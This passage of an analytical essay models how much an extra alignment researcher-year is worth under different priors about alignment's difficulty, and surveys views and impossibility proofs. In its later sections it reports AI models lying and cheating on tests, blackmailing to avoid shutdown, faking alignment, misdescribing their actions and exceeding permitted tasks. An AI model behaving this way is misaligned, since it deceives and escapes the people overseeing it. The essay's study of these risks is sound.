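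A heavier tail therefore doesn't always make extra work look more valuable. Both curves have the same quartiles and a total probability of one, so more probability far from the median leaves less at moderate distances. The Cauchy curve is higher than the normal within about half an order of magnitude of the median, lower from there to about three orders, and higher again beyond that. Switching from a normal prior to a Cauchy would lower the estimated value of another researcher for someone who thinks the field is likely to fall short by a factor of 100, but raise it for someone who thinks the factor is likely to be 10,000.

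Within one order of magnitude of the median, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of at most 1.6, which is less than the effect of doubling the width. Four orders of magnitude from the median, the Cauchy curve is 2.6 times as high as the normal. At six orders, it is more than 100 times as high, so if a person expects the field to fall that far short, their choice of shape largely determines their estimate.

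The Cauchy prior is also hard to believe because it gives an 8% chance that alignment takes less than one researcher-year and an 8% chance that it takes more than 100 million. The normal and logistic priors give each of these cases 0.3% and 1.2%, respectively.

Any smooth curve removes the problem with the steam-engine figures. A normal prior with the same median and quartiles as the range from 15,000 to 3.5 million gives an estimate of 0.42 in 100,000 for a field that will reach 27,000 researcher-years. Raising the lower figure from 15,000 to 30,000 reduces this estimate to 0.31 in 100,000, whereas the log-uniform estimate fell from 0.68 in 100,000 to zero.

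None of the four curves has more than one peak, but some people's beliefs do. *How hard a problem is alignment?* describes the curve labelled "Anthropic" on Olah's diagram as peaking between the steam engine and Apollo and again near the impossible end. Someone with this belief could not capture it by adjusting the tail of a single bell curve, and would need to treat the cases near the impossible end separately.

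### How much uncertainty makes extra work most valuable?

With a normal prior, the value of extra work rises gradually as a pessimist becomes less certain, instead of jumping when the range reaches R. Let s be the prior's standard deviation and c the distance between R and the median, both in orders of magnitude. The height of the curve at R is

f = exp(−c²/2s²) / (s·√(2π))

Increasing s has two effects on this height. It moves probability out from the centre towards R, which raises the exponential, and it flattens the whole curve, which lowers the height through the s in the denominator. The rate at which ln f changes with s is

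c²/s³ − 1/s

which is positive when s is smaller than c, zero when they are equal, and negative when s is larger. The value of another researcher-year is therefore greatest when the standard deviation equals the distance from the median.

In the next table, R is 10,000 and the median difficulty is 1,000,000, so c is 2:

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance of success | Gain from one more researcher-year |
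|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.001 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.23 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.53 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.38 in 100,000 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.21 in 100,000 |

Assuming too little uncertainty lowers the estimate more than assuming too much. Doubling the standard deviation from 2, where the estimate is highest, lowers the estimate by about a quarter, while halving it lowers the estimate by more than half. Quadrupling it lowers the estimate by 60%, while dividing it by four reduces the estimate to almost nothing. A pessimist who is unsure how much uncertainty to assume should therefore err towards more.

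With a normal prior, the value of extra work is highest when s equals c, which puts R one standard deviation from the median. The chance of success is then 16% for a pessimist and 84% for an optimist, whatever the distance. A person whose chance of success is below 16% would value extra work more if they became less sure of the difficulty without changing their median. Between 16% and 84%, more uncertainty lowers the value.

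This is consistent with Forethought's result that more uncertainty about the chance of success always lowers the expected gain, because that result assumes a fixed average chance of success. Here the median difficulty is fixed instead, and the chance of success rises from almost nothing to 40% as the curve widens.

### Where is the steep part of the success curve?

A graph of the chance of success against effort is often S-shaped. It is flat while success is very unlikely, then steep, then flat again once success is nearly certain. Extra work is most useful in the steep middle part if the horizontal axis shows effort, but not necessarily if it shows the logarithm of effort.

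With a normal prior over the logarithm of D, the curve on a logarithmic axis is steepest at the median difficulty. But one researcher-year covers less of that axis as the field grows. Its value is f/(R·ln 10), and as R rises towards the median, f increases while 1/R decreases. The two changes balance at

s²·ln 10

orders of magnitude below the median, and this is where a researcher-year is worth most.

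If the median is 10,000 researcher-years and the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the value of one more researcher-year peaks at about 2,700 researcher-years. With a standard deviation of one order, it peaks at 50. The normal curve in the four-way comparison has a standard deviation of 1.48 orders, so its peak is at 0.09 researcher-years, or about one month of work, and practically every researcher-year is worth less than the one before. The value at R = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 is 9.3, 1.17 and 0.093 in 100,000, a decline much like that with the log-uniform prior.

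Cotton-Barratt made this point in reply to a reader of an essay he wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord about how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They suggest that a slow transition, over years or decades, could attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, while a fast one, over months or less, would leave little time for more. They conclude that safety research should generally focus on the fast case, where less work will be done in total and each addition should have a larger effect.

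The reader asked whether this depended on where each case falls on an S-shaped curve, since adding to a small effort might achieve very little if it is on the flat part at the bottom. Cotton-Barratt replied that the curve was plausible with a logarithmic axis, but that marginal impact would then probably be higher towards the left than in the middle. He expected only a modest adjustment, because he thought no argument about the problem's difficulty was robust enough to justify a narrow prior.

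Suppose the field reaches 1,000 researcher-years in the fast case and 100,000 in the slow case. If the median difficulty is 10,000 researcher-years and the standard deviation is 1.48 orders of magnitude, both cases lie one order of magnitude from the median, so the probability density on the log scale is the same at both. One more researcher-year is then worth 100 times as much in the fast case, because the field is 100 times smaller. If the median is 1,000,000, the density is much lower in the fast case than in the slow case, but the extra year is still worth 16 times as much in the fast case. A narrow enough prior can reverse this result. With a median of 100,000 and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the extra year is worth 30 times as much in the slow case.

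Cotton-Barratt allowed that someone could have good reason to believe in an S-curve on an ordinary axis, but only if they understood the problem very well and were justifiably confident in that understanding. For example, someone might believe D is about 10,000 researcher-years, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Another researcher-year would then be worth 0.9 in 100,000 in a field of 5,000 and 20 in 100,000 in a field of 10,000. Extra work would be most useful in the middle of the curve, but few people could claim to know the difficulty of alignment to within 20%.

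### Constant gains in log-odds

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to value research without first agreeing on how hard alignment is. Suppose that success requires the quality of the field's research to exceed some threshold T. The quality actually achieved is partly a matter of chance and follows a logistic distribution with mean m and scale k. The chance of success is then

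p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − T)/k))

and the log-odds are simply (m − T)/k. Research that raises m by one unit adds 1/k to the log-odds wherever the threshold is.

Christiano illustrated the idea with two people, one who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another who puts it at 99%. An advance that both regarded as an incredible success might lower the first estimate to 10% and the second to 98%. The two changes multiply the odds of a good outcome by nearly the same factor (2.25 and 2.02), but the first lowers the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points and the second by only one.

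Another participant in the discussion compared this to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning the first digit makes a random guess ten times more likely to open the lock, whether it has three dials or ten. But the chance rises by 9 in 1,000 with three dials and by only 9 in 10 billion with ten.

People who disagree about the difficulty can therefore agree on how much an advance raises the log-odds of success and still disagree about its value. Expected lives saved depend on the probability of success, and a small step in log-odds raises that probability in proportion to p(1 − p), the factor in Forethought's model. This factor is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1%, so the same step adds about 25 times less probability at 1%. The gap is smaller for larger steps. For example, doubling the odds adds 16.7 percentage points at 50% and 0.98 at 1%,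 a ratio of 17.

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a more extreme case. An investor in a company that builds trading drones hopes that advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against it are a million to one, and that good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one. This would multiply the chance of success by five but add only 4 in 1,000,000. If the project had started with a 15% chance, multiplying its odds by five would have raised the chance to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large. The expert therefore advises giving up on some projects and trying to improve those that already have a reasonable chance.

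*Success without dignity* uses the same curve to argue for more work on AI risk. It puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the specialist research field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and concludes that the world is not stuck at the bottom of the curve. At 10%, a small increase in log-odds raises the chance by 36% as much as it would at 50%. Between 10% and 90%, the effect is within a factor of three of its maximum, so disagreements inside that range matter much less than whether the true chance is far below it.

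However, Christiano's unit is research quality, and he did not specify how much quality a researcher-year adds. If quality grew in proportion to effort, every researcher-year would add the same amount to the log-odds of success, and extra work would be most valuable at a 50% chance of success. The chance of success plotted against effort on an ordinary axis would then be an S-curve, which requires the detailed knowledge that Cotton-Barratt asked for.

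If quality grows with the logarithm of effort instead, his argument leads to the logistic prior in the four-way comparison. With quartiles one order of magnitude from the median, each tenfold increase in effort triples the odds of success, and each doubling multiplies them by 1.39. One more researcher-year is worth

0.477 · p(1 − p) / R

where 0.477 is the base-10 logarithm of 3. The gain in log-odds from one researcher-year is now 0.477/R, so it shrinks as the field grows. Forethought warns that the effect of a unit of effort on the log-odds can vary within a single problem, and this is one way it could happen.

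When the chance of success is low, another researcher can therefore be worth either less or more than when it is even. With a field of 10,000 researcher-years and a median difficulty of 10,000, the chance of success is 50%, and one more researcher-year raises that chance by 1.19 in 100,000. If the median rises to 1,000,000, the chance falls to 10% and the extra year adds 0.43 in 100,000, just over a third as much. If the median stays at 10,000 but the field reaches only 100 researcher-years, the chance also falls to 10%, but the extra year adds 43 in 100,000, about 36 times as much as in the first case.

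## What does a chance that alignment is solved by default do?

A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so neither a log-uniform prior nor the smooth curves assign any probability to alignment needing no dedicated work. Someone who takes this possibility seriously has to assign it a separate probability, and may want to do the same for the possibility that no amount of work would be enough.

The prior then has three parts. The default share d covers the case where alignment succeeds without any dedicated effort, the impossible share i covers the case where it cannot succeed, and the middle share m = 1 − d − i covers everything in between. If the middle share is log-uniform between L and U, then

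P(solved by R) = d + m·ln(R/L) / w

Marginal value = m / (R·w)

for any R inside the range. An extra researcher-year changes nothing in the default case or the impossible case, so only the middle share contributes to its value. For now, suppose the impossible share is zero, so that m = 1 − d.

### Default success as a lower bound

Lowering L has the same effect as adding a default share. If the baseline range starts at 1 researcher-year instead of 100, it covers six orders of magnitude instead of four, and a third of the probability lies below 100. The chance of success rises from 50% to 67%, and the value of one more researcher-year falls by a third, from 1.09 to 0.72 in 100,000. Leaving L at 100 and setting d to one third gives the same figures, because a field that will do 10,000 researcher-years of work succeeds whether D is 50 or zero.

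The two beliefs give different estimates of the value of extra work only for a field that will do less than 100 researcher-years of work. Extra work could still be useful to such a field if the range starts at 1, but not if the easy cases need no work.

Moving the lower bound, L, is an awkward way to express strong optimism. A default share of 50% would require an L of 0.01 researcher-years, or less than four days, and a share of 90% would require 10^-34 researcher-years, which has no practical meaning. Anyone who tests only plausible values of L will therefore miss how far optimism can reduce the value of extra work.

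### Absolute and proportional gains

The remaining risk is the probability that the field fails with R researcher-years of work. With no impossible share, it is

Remaining risk = m·ln(U/R) / w

One more researcher-year reduces this by m/(R·w). Dividing the reduction by the risk gives

Proportional cut = 1 / (R·ln(U/R))

The middle share and the lower bound have both dropped out because the remaining risk comes entirely from difficulties above R. A default share shrinks the probability of all those difficulties by the same factor, including the small part between R and R + 1. The same holds for a prior of any shape.

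With the baseline range and R = 10,000, the figures are:

| Default share | Chance of success | Remaining risk | Gain from one more researcher-year | Proportional cut in remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.09 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 33% | 67% | 33% | 0.72 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.54 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.11 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
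| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.011 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |

The value of another researcher is proportional to m, the chance that alignment isn't solved by default. Estimates of that value therefore differ by at most a factor of two among people who put the default share anywhere between zero and 50%. They differ by a factor of ten between people who put it at 90% and people who put it at 99%, even though both groups would describe themselves as confident. Because of the same proportionality, someone who can't decide between two default shares can average them.

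The absolute gain is the right measure for choosing between alignment and another cause. In the earlier example of a failure that would kill a billion people, a default share of 50% halves the 109,000 lives that ten years of work would save in expectation. Someone choosing between alignment and pandemic prevention needs to know whether to halve that figure. The same applies to a choice between alignment and preventing people from deliberately using AI to cause harm. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on Olah's scale, points out that the risk from misuse of an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align. Misuse is therefore a relatively bigger problem if alignment is easy.

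A chance that alignment is solved by default doesn't affect the choice between two ways of reducing the same risk if both are useful only when alignment isn't solved by default. Suppose a funder has a fixed budget for preventing disaster from misaligned AI and is comparing alignment research with a campaign to slow AI development. If neither helps when alignment is solved by default, the chance of that outcome reduces the value of both by the same factor, so the better option stays the same. Two funders with such a budget could therefore agree on every grant even if one thought the risk was ten times larger than the other did.

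The calculator in Hazem (2026), *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fixed proportion, 5% by default, so the value of a career is roughly proportional to the initial risk. Halving that risk from 0.75% to 0.38% roughly halves the value. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% would make the career about 33 times as valuable, with the same assumption about how much research reduces risk. Hazem has since warned that other numbers in the post may also be wrong.

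In the threshold model, a doubling cuts the remaining risk by one divided by the number of doublings left between R and U. The baseline leaves 6.6 doublings, so the next one removes 15% of the remaining risk. Hazem's 5% cut would mean that 20 doublings were left, which puts the upper bound at about 10 billion researcher-years for a field at 10,000, so it is considerably more pessimistic about research than the baseline. The cut grows as the field approaches the upper bound, and in the baseline it reaches 30% at 100,000 researcher-years.

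Multiplying a forecast of the remaining risk by the proportional cut also gives an estimate of the marginal value. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, experienced forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts in the field put it at 3%. With the baseline cut, these forecasts give 0.008 and 0.065 in 100,000 for one more researcher-year, compared with 0.54 for Samotsvety's 25%. The highest forecast is 66 times the lowest, a far larger gap than any reasonable disagreement about the width of the range could produce. But a forecaster may give a low number for reasons other than confidence that alignment is easy. They may think that powerful AI won't arrive by 2100, in which case another alignment researcher also adds nothing by then, or that a failure would leave survivors, in which case another researcher could still prevent great harm.

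### Likely disaster without any effort

Hazem took the idea of a fixed cut per doubling from a comment on a 2022 post about the value of careers in AI safety. The post assumed that alignment researchers had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the number of researchers. The commenter objected that this gives the average contribution rather than a newcomer's marginal contribution. A field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. Under the baseline prior, dividing the field's 50% chance of success by its 10,000 researcher-years gives 5 in 100,000 per researcher-year, 4.6 times the marginal value.

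The commenter proposed spreading the probability that research makes the difference over successive doublings of effort, and said that if disaster is likely with no effort, more of this probability is left to spread over the positive levels of effort. In the three-part prior, a smaller d leaves a larger m. Someone who thinks disaster would be 90% likely without any effort values another researcher-year at 0.98 in 100,000, while someone who thinks it would be 10% likely values it at 0.11 in 100,000.

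Pessimism about what happens without any effort can therefore be a reason to do more research, but only if the pessimist thinks research could succeed. The chance of disaster at zero effort is m + i, so a pessimist who puts most of it in i, the impossible share, has little left for m.

### What does "by default" mean?

People use "by default" in at least three senses. It can mean that nobody does any alignment work. It can mean that companies do only the work needed to sell their products, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions. Or it can mean that the field does R, all the work it is likely to do without one more researcher.

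Each sense gives a different default share, but all of them should give the same marginal value. Suppose the baseline prior is correct, with no chance that alignment needs zero work, and that commercial work will supply 1,000 of the field's 10,000 researcher-years. Commercial work alone then has a 25% chance of solving alignment, and all the expected work together has a 50% chance. If either figure is to serve as the default share, the range for the middle share has to start where that work ends:

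| Work included in "default" | Chance that it solves alignment | Where the remaining range starts | Gain from one more researcher-year | Gain if the range still starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 1.09 in 100,000 | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| Commercial work | 25% | 1,000 | 1.09 in 100,000 | 0.81 in 100,000 |
| All expected work | 50% | 10,000 | 1.09 in 100,000 | 0.54 in 100,000 |

The last column counts the same effort twice. For example, someone might believe that the field's expected work has a 50% chance of success and enter this as the default share. If they then credit the same 10,000 researcher-years with a further chance of success inside the range, the total chance of success becomes 75% instead of the 50% they believe, and the estimated value of another researcher is half the correct value.

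The opposite mistake is to leave commercial work out of both the default share and R. If companies supplied 9,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years, leaving those years out would reduce R to 1,000 and make another researcher look ten times as valuable.

### How hard do people think alignment is?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough for alignment. Its examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and Constitutional AI, where an AI system supplies much of the feedback using written principles. Intermediate scenarios need substantial further work, and in pessimistic ones alignment is impossible. Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each type of scenario was.

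Olah's scale describes the same uncertainty in more detail. He sees alignment research as a way to handle harder and harder scenarios, and thinks researchers should go further than current safety work has. His view is close to the threshold model, in which each addition to R covers slightly harder versions of the problem.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, D is no larger than the work the field had done by 2023. That work includes inventing RLHF and Constitutional AI, so the scenario is not strictly "solved by default". Someone who gives this scenario a 30% chance would count that work twice by entering 30% as d and also including the work in R.

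The only published odds for the three scenarios come from *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, a small prediction market on which scenario Anthropic will eventually endorse. It gave 11% to the optimistic scenario, 56% to the intermediate, 4% to the pessimistic, and 29% to no statement before 2030. What Anthropic announces would be at best indirect evidence of how difficult alignment is.

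*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* replaces Olah's engineering projects with the techniques that would be sufficient:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable goals and instructions, with no special training |
| 2 | RLHF, applied carefully in a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise work that unaided people cannot judge |
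| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory of misalignment worked out in advance, because such experiments would be useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that abandons deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

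Level 1 corresponds to the default share and level 10 to the impossible share. But according to the essay, people sometimes also use "alignment by default" to mean that RLHF or Constitutional AI would be enough, which is level 2 or 3.

From level 4 onwards, good behaviour in ordinary tests is no longer enough. The essay assumes that a system which understands its situation well enough to get perfect ratings has probably learned to show its evaluators what they want to see. It also assumes that, from level 8 onwards, systems suddenly become able to evade every attempt to control their behaviour.

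The levels are ordered by difficulty but not evenly spaced. The essay suggests large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Giving each level the same probability would therefore not produce a log-uniform prior over researcher-years. Nobody has estimated how many researcher-years each level would take.

The essay also warns that a technique that proves insufficient can do harm by making AI more capable and hiding its bad behaviour. In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The formula leaves out this harm because it treats every researcher-year as progress towards D. With a thousand people working on alignment, a researcher-year that brings powerful AI forward by more than about nine hours takes away more work than it adds. The lost work makes no difference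 if alignment is solved by default, but it lowers the chance of success if D is close to R.

### What do current models show?

The ten levels describe what it would take to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as a whole. According to the essay, GPT-4 is between levels 2 and 3, but a slightly stronger model might need level 5. Evidence that current models are easy to align therefore supports a larger default share only if stronger models will be similarly easy to align.

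Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is among the more optimistic people in the field. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says he was nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, were lying and cheating on tests. Automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third judges what happens, have since shown large improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still.

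Leike's main lesson is that simple measures work very well. Anthropic added some training data and prompts aimed at behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and it has seen almost none of this behaviour in its tests since Sonnet 4.5. Even so, Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem and reports little progress on training models for tasks where success is hard to judge.

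His optimism about stronger systems depends on a plan to build AI that is as good at alignment research as people and trustworthy enough to do it. In the threshold model, the work of such systems belongs in R, not in the default share. This distinction affects the value of another researcher-year even when the chance of success is the same. A default share of 50% raises the baseline chance of success to 75%, and another researcher-year then adds 0.54 in 100,000. If automated research instead added the equivalent of 90,000 researcher-years, the chance of success would also be 75%, but another researcher-year would add only 0.11 in 100,000.

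Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) starts from similar evidence. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would place the problem between trivial and the steam engine, and would expect to solve it. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, because the field has not yet encountered the problems that were expected to make alignment hard.

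One of those problems is supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. This has hardly been tested, because people can still check current models by reading what they did. Another is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Researchers have found models that only pretended to be aligned, but these were easy to catch, often because they wrote down their plans. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such plans better.

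In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chances that three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to training on text alone, 10–15% to reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a harmful persona, and 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Success at long tasks often requires gaining money and influence, so this training could produce systems that pursue power and conceal their aims. He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, but still considers the third source the most worrying and says that developers have done little training of this kind. If at most one of the three catastrophes could occur, their combined chance would have fallen from 35–50% to 31–45%.

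The fall is small partly because Hubinger had already expected text training to be fairly safe. Someone replying to his post argued that current models provide more evidence than he allows, because many pessimists had predicted ruthless optimisers and the models turned out to be more like people. Anyone who made that prediction has reason to raise their probability of alignment by default further than Hubinger does.

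Researchers build "model organisms" to get evidence about the harder problems before they arise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes these as artificial settings that make misalignment easy to study in real models. Hubinger wants to use them to study training on long tasks. If misalignment appeared readily in such experiments and persisted despite attempts to remove it, that would be a better reason to lower the estimated chance that alignment is solved by default than anything a current chatbot does.

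Alignment is not guaranteed to improve from one model to the next either. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also cites an earlier OpenAI report, in which the company doubted that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

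This is evidence against the idea that more capable models become better aligned without further work, and it also raises doubts about commercial work as a source of alignment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to encourage this persistence while keeping a model within its limits. Customers want both, so training for one commercial goal may have damaged another, although OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

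However, OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, and the company plans to correct it with reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. A fault that developers can detect and train away is one of Hubinger's easier cases. If someone with a default share of 50% thinks a failure like this is twice as likely when alignment needs dedicated work, their default share should fall to 33%. That raises the value of another researcher-year from 0.54 to 0.72 in 100,000. If the planned correction works, they may have reason to expect a lower D within the middle range. They would not have reason to raise the default share back to 50%, because the correction is itself alignment work.

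A developer's favourable assessment of its own models would also be weak evidence. Anthropic had two teams review a pilot risk report in 2025. Both accepted its conclusion about the level of risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence, and the company substantially revised its account of what could go wrong. The risk from a model depends on its abilities, how closely people watch it and how well aligned it is. A badly aligned model could get a low risk rating because it was too weak to do much damage, and that rating would not be evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

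## What if alignment is impossible, or needs more effort than any field could supply?

The baseline range stops at 1,000,000 researcher-years, but alignment could be harder than that. If the upper bound U rises to a billion researcher-years while L stays at 100 and R at 10,000, the range covers seven orders of magnitude instead of four, with a seventh of the probability in each. The chance of success falls from 50% to 29%, and the amount one more researcher-year adds to that chance falls from 1.09 to 0.62 in 100,000.

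Three sevenths of the probability, or 43%, now lies above the old upper bound, and the other 57% is still spread evenly between 100 and 1,000,000 on the logarithmic scale. Raising U therefore reduces both the chance of success and the marginal value to 57% of their baseline values.

For one researcher, it makes no difference where the 43% goes. The marginal value depends only on the density at R, which is the chance that D falls within the next researcher-year. Someone who could enlarge the field many times over does need to know, as the next table shows:

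| Where the 43% lies | Gain from one more researcher-year | Success at R = 10,000 | Success at R = 1,000,000 | Success at R = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 million and 10 million | 0.62 in 100,000 | 29% | 57% | 100% |
| Between 1 million and 1 billion | 0.62 in 100,000 | 29% | 57% | 71% |
| Nowhere, because alignment is impossible | 0.62 in 100,000 | 29% | 57% | 57% |

Making the field a thousand times larger adds 71 percentage points if the hard cases need at most ten million researcher-years, but only 29 points if they are impossible. Making it a hundred times larger adds 29 points in every row. A government planning a crash programme might therefore want to know how hard the hardest cases are, but a student choosing a career doesn't need to.

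Which part of the range the 43% comes from does matter to the student. Raising U lowers the probability of every part of the range in proportion. If a pessimist instead moved the 25% between 100,000 and 1,000,000 to above 1,000,000, the density at R would not change, and one more researcher-year would still add 1.09 in 100,000.

Raising U is an awkward way to express strong pessimism. Putting half of the probability above 1,000,000 researcher-years requires a U of 10^10, and putting 90% there requires 10^42. Cotton-Barratt notes that even a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, assumes that enough work would solve any problem, which is not true of all problems. The impossible share i in the three-part prior accounts for unsolvable problems directly.

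### Why an impossible share differs from a default share

An impossible share of 50% lowers the value of another researcher-year to 0.54 in 100,000, exactly as a default share of 50% does. The remaining risk is very different. It is 25% with the default share and 75% with the impossible share, so the same absolute gain is a much smaller fraction of the risk. In general,

Proportional cut = 1 / (R·[ln(U/R) + w·i/m])

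The term w·i/m is zero when there is no impossible share, and it grows quickly as i rises:

| Impossible share | Chance of success | Remaining risk | Gain from one more researcher-year | Proportional cut in remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.09 in 100,000 | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 33% | 33% | 67% | 0.72 in 100,000 | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.54 in 100,000 | 0.72 in 100,000 |
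| 90% | 5% | 95% | 0.11 in 100,000 | 0.11 in 100,000 |

If there is a 50% chance that alignment is impossible, the proportional cut in risk is a third of the baseline figure. Multiplying a forecast of the risk by the baseline cut therefore overestimates the reduction if the forecaster thinks alignment may be impossible. With a forecast of 75%, this method gives 1.63 in 100,000, three times the correct value.

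An impossible share can also change which way of reducing the risk is best. Suppose a year of campaigning against the construction of dangerous AI removes 1 in 100,000 of whatever risk remains. With no impossible share, a year of campaigning reduces the risk by 0.50 in 100,000 and a year of research reduces it by 1.09 in 100,000. With an impossible share of 50%, the reductions are 0.75 for campaigning and 0.54 for research. The two are equal at an impossible share of about 37%. Campaigning gains value as the impossible share rises because a decision not to build a system protects people even if nobody could have aligned it.

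### Proofs about checking programs

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that alignment, or verifying it, is mathematically impossible. Many rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

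Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no verifier can correctly tell whether any given AI system is aligned. Suppose such a verifier existed. An adversary could write a system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the system's own code. If the verifier approves the system, the system produces a harmful output. If the verifier rejects it, the system behaves well. The verifier is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

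*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside these theorems, objects to treating the verification of aligned behaviour as an engineering problem that enough effort would solve. Rice's theorem, it argues, implies that the guarantees can never be total. If alignment required a total guarantee, D would be infinite and all the probability would go to the impossible share.

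But the theorem concerns a verifier that must handle every program, including programs written to defeat it. A developer only has to be right about one system, and can choose which system to build. For example, programmers can prove that some programs will stop running, even though no procedure can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem also applies only if at least one program has the property. If no program could be aligned, a verifier could reject every program and always be right, so alignment would be decidable. Applying the theorem to alignment therefore assumes that aligned programs exist. But those programs might all be useless, like one that halts immediately, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a capable system can be aligned.

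Melo and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from their proof. They recommend building AI from components and operations already proved safe, so that everything made from them is safe too. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation and accepts inputs of limited size, so in principle someone could test every input. But even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters, has around 10^301 possible values, far too many to test in practice. The paper's more practical suggestion is a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

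The filter guarantees that the system never produces an output that fails the filter's test. But somebody has to write a test for acceptable outputs, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty. Their construction refutes the claim that Rice's theorem makes alignment impossible, but writing the test could still take an enormous amount of work.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that alignment remains unverifiable even if AI systems are finite. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but the search may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, more than any computer could check. He adds that certifying a system as safe doesn't certify what it becomes after changing its own code.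 Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a 1950 result in logic, rules out a procedure that certifies safety across all possible finite systems.

His main new result is a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system's change to itself will preserve its safety. In his view, having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

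That conclusion goes further than the proof, which assumes a rule of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. If every new version had to keep the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, the system could still change in other ways, but no safe system would become unsafe and the proof would not apply. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that this restriction makes the system less general. He thinks all the usual methods of containment sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

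This reply matters commercially, because a less general system may lose out to a more general one. It doesn't establish that alignment is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his result implies only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe.

### Proofs about cost and rarity

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that aligning AI through machine learning involves a contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behaviour. To teach a system those rules safely, they would need examples covering every case, and producing the examples would require the list. Yao supports this with five mathematical arguments, two of which bear most directly on whether an aligned system can exist.

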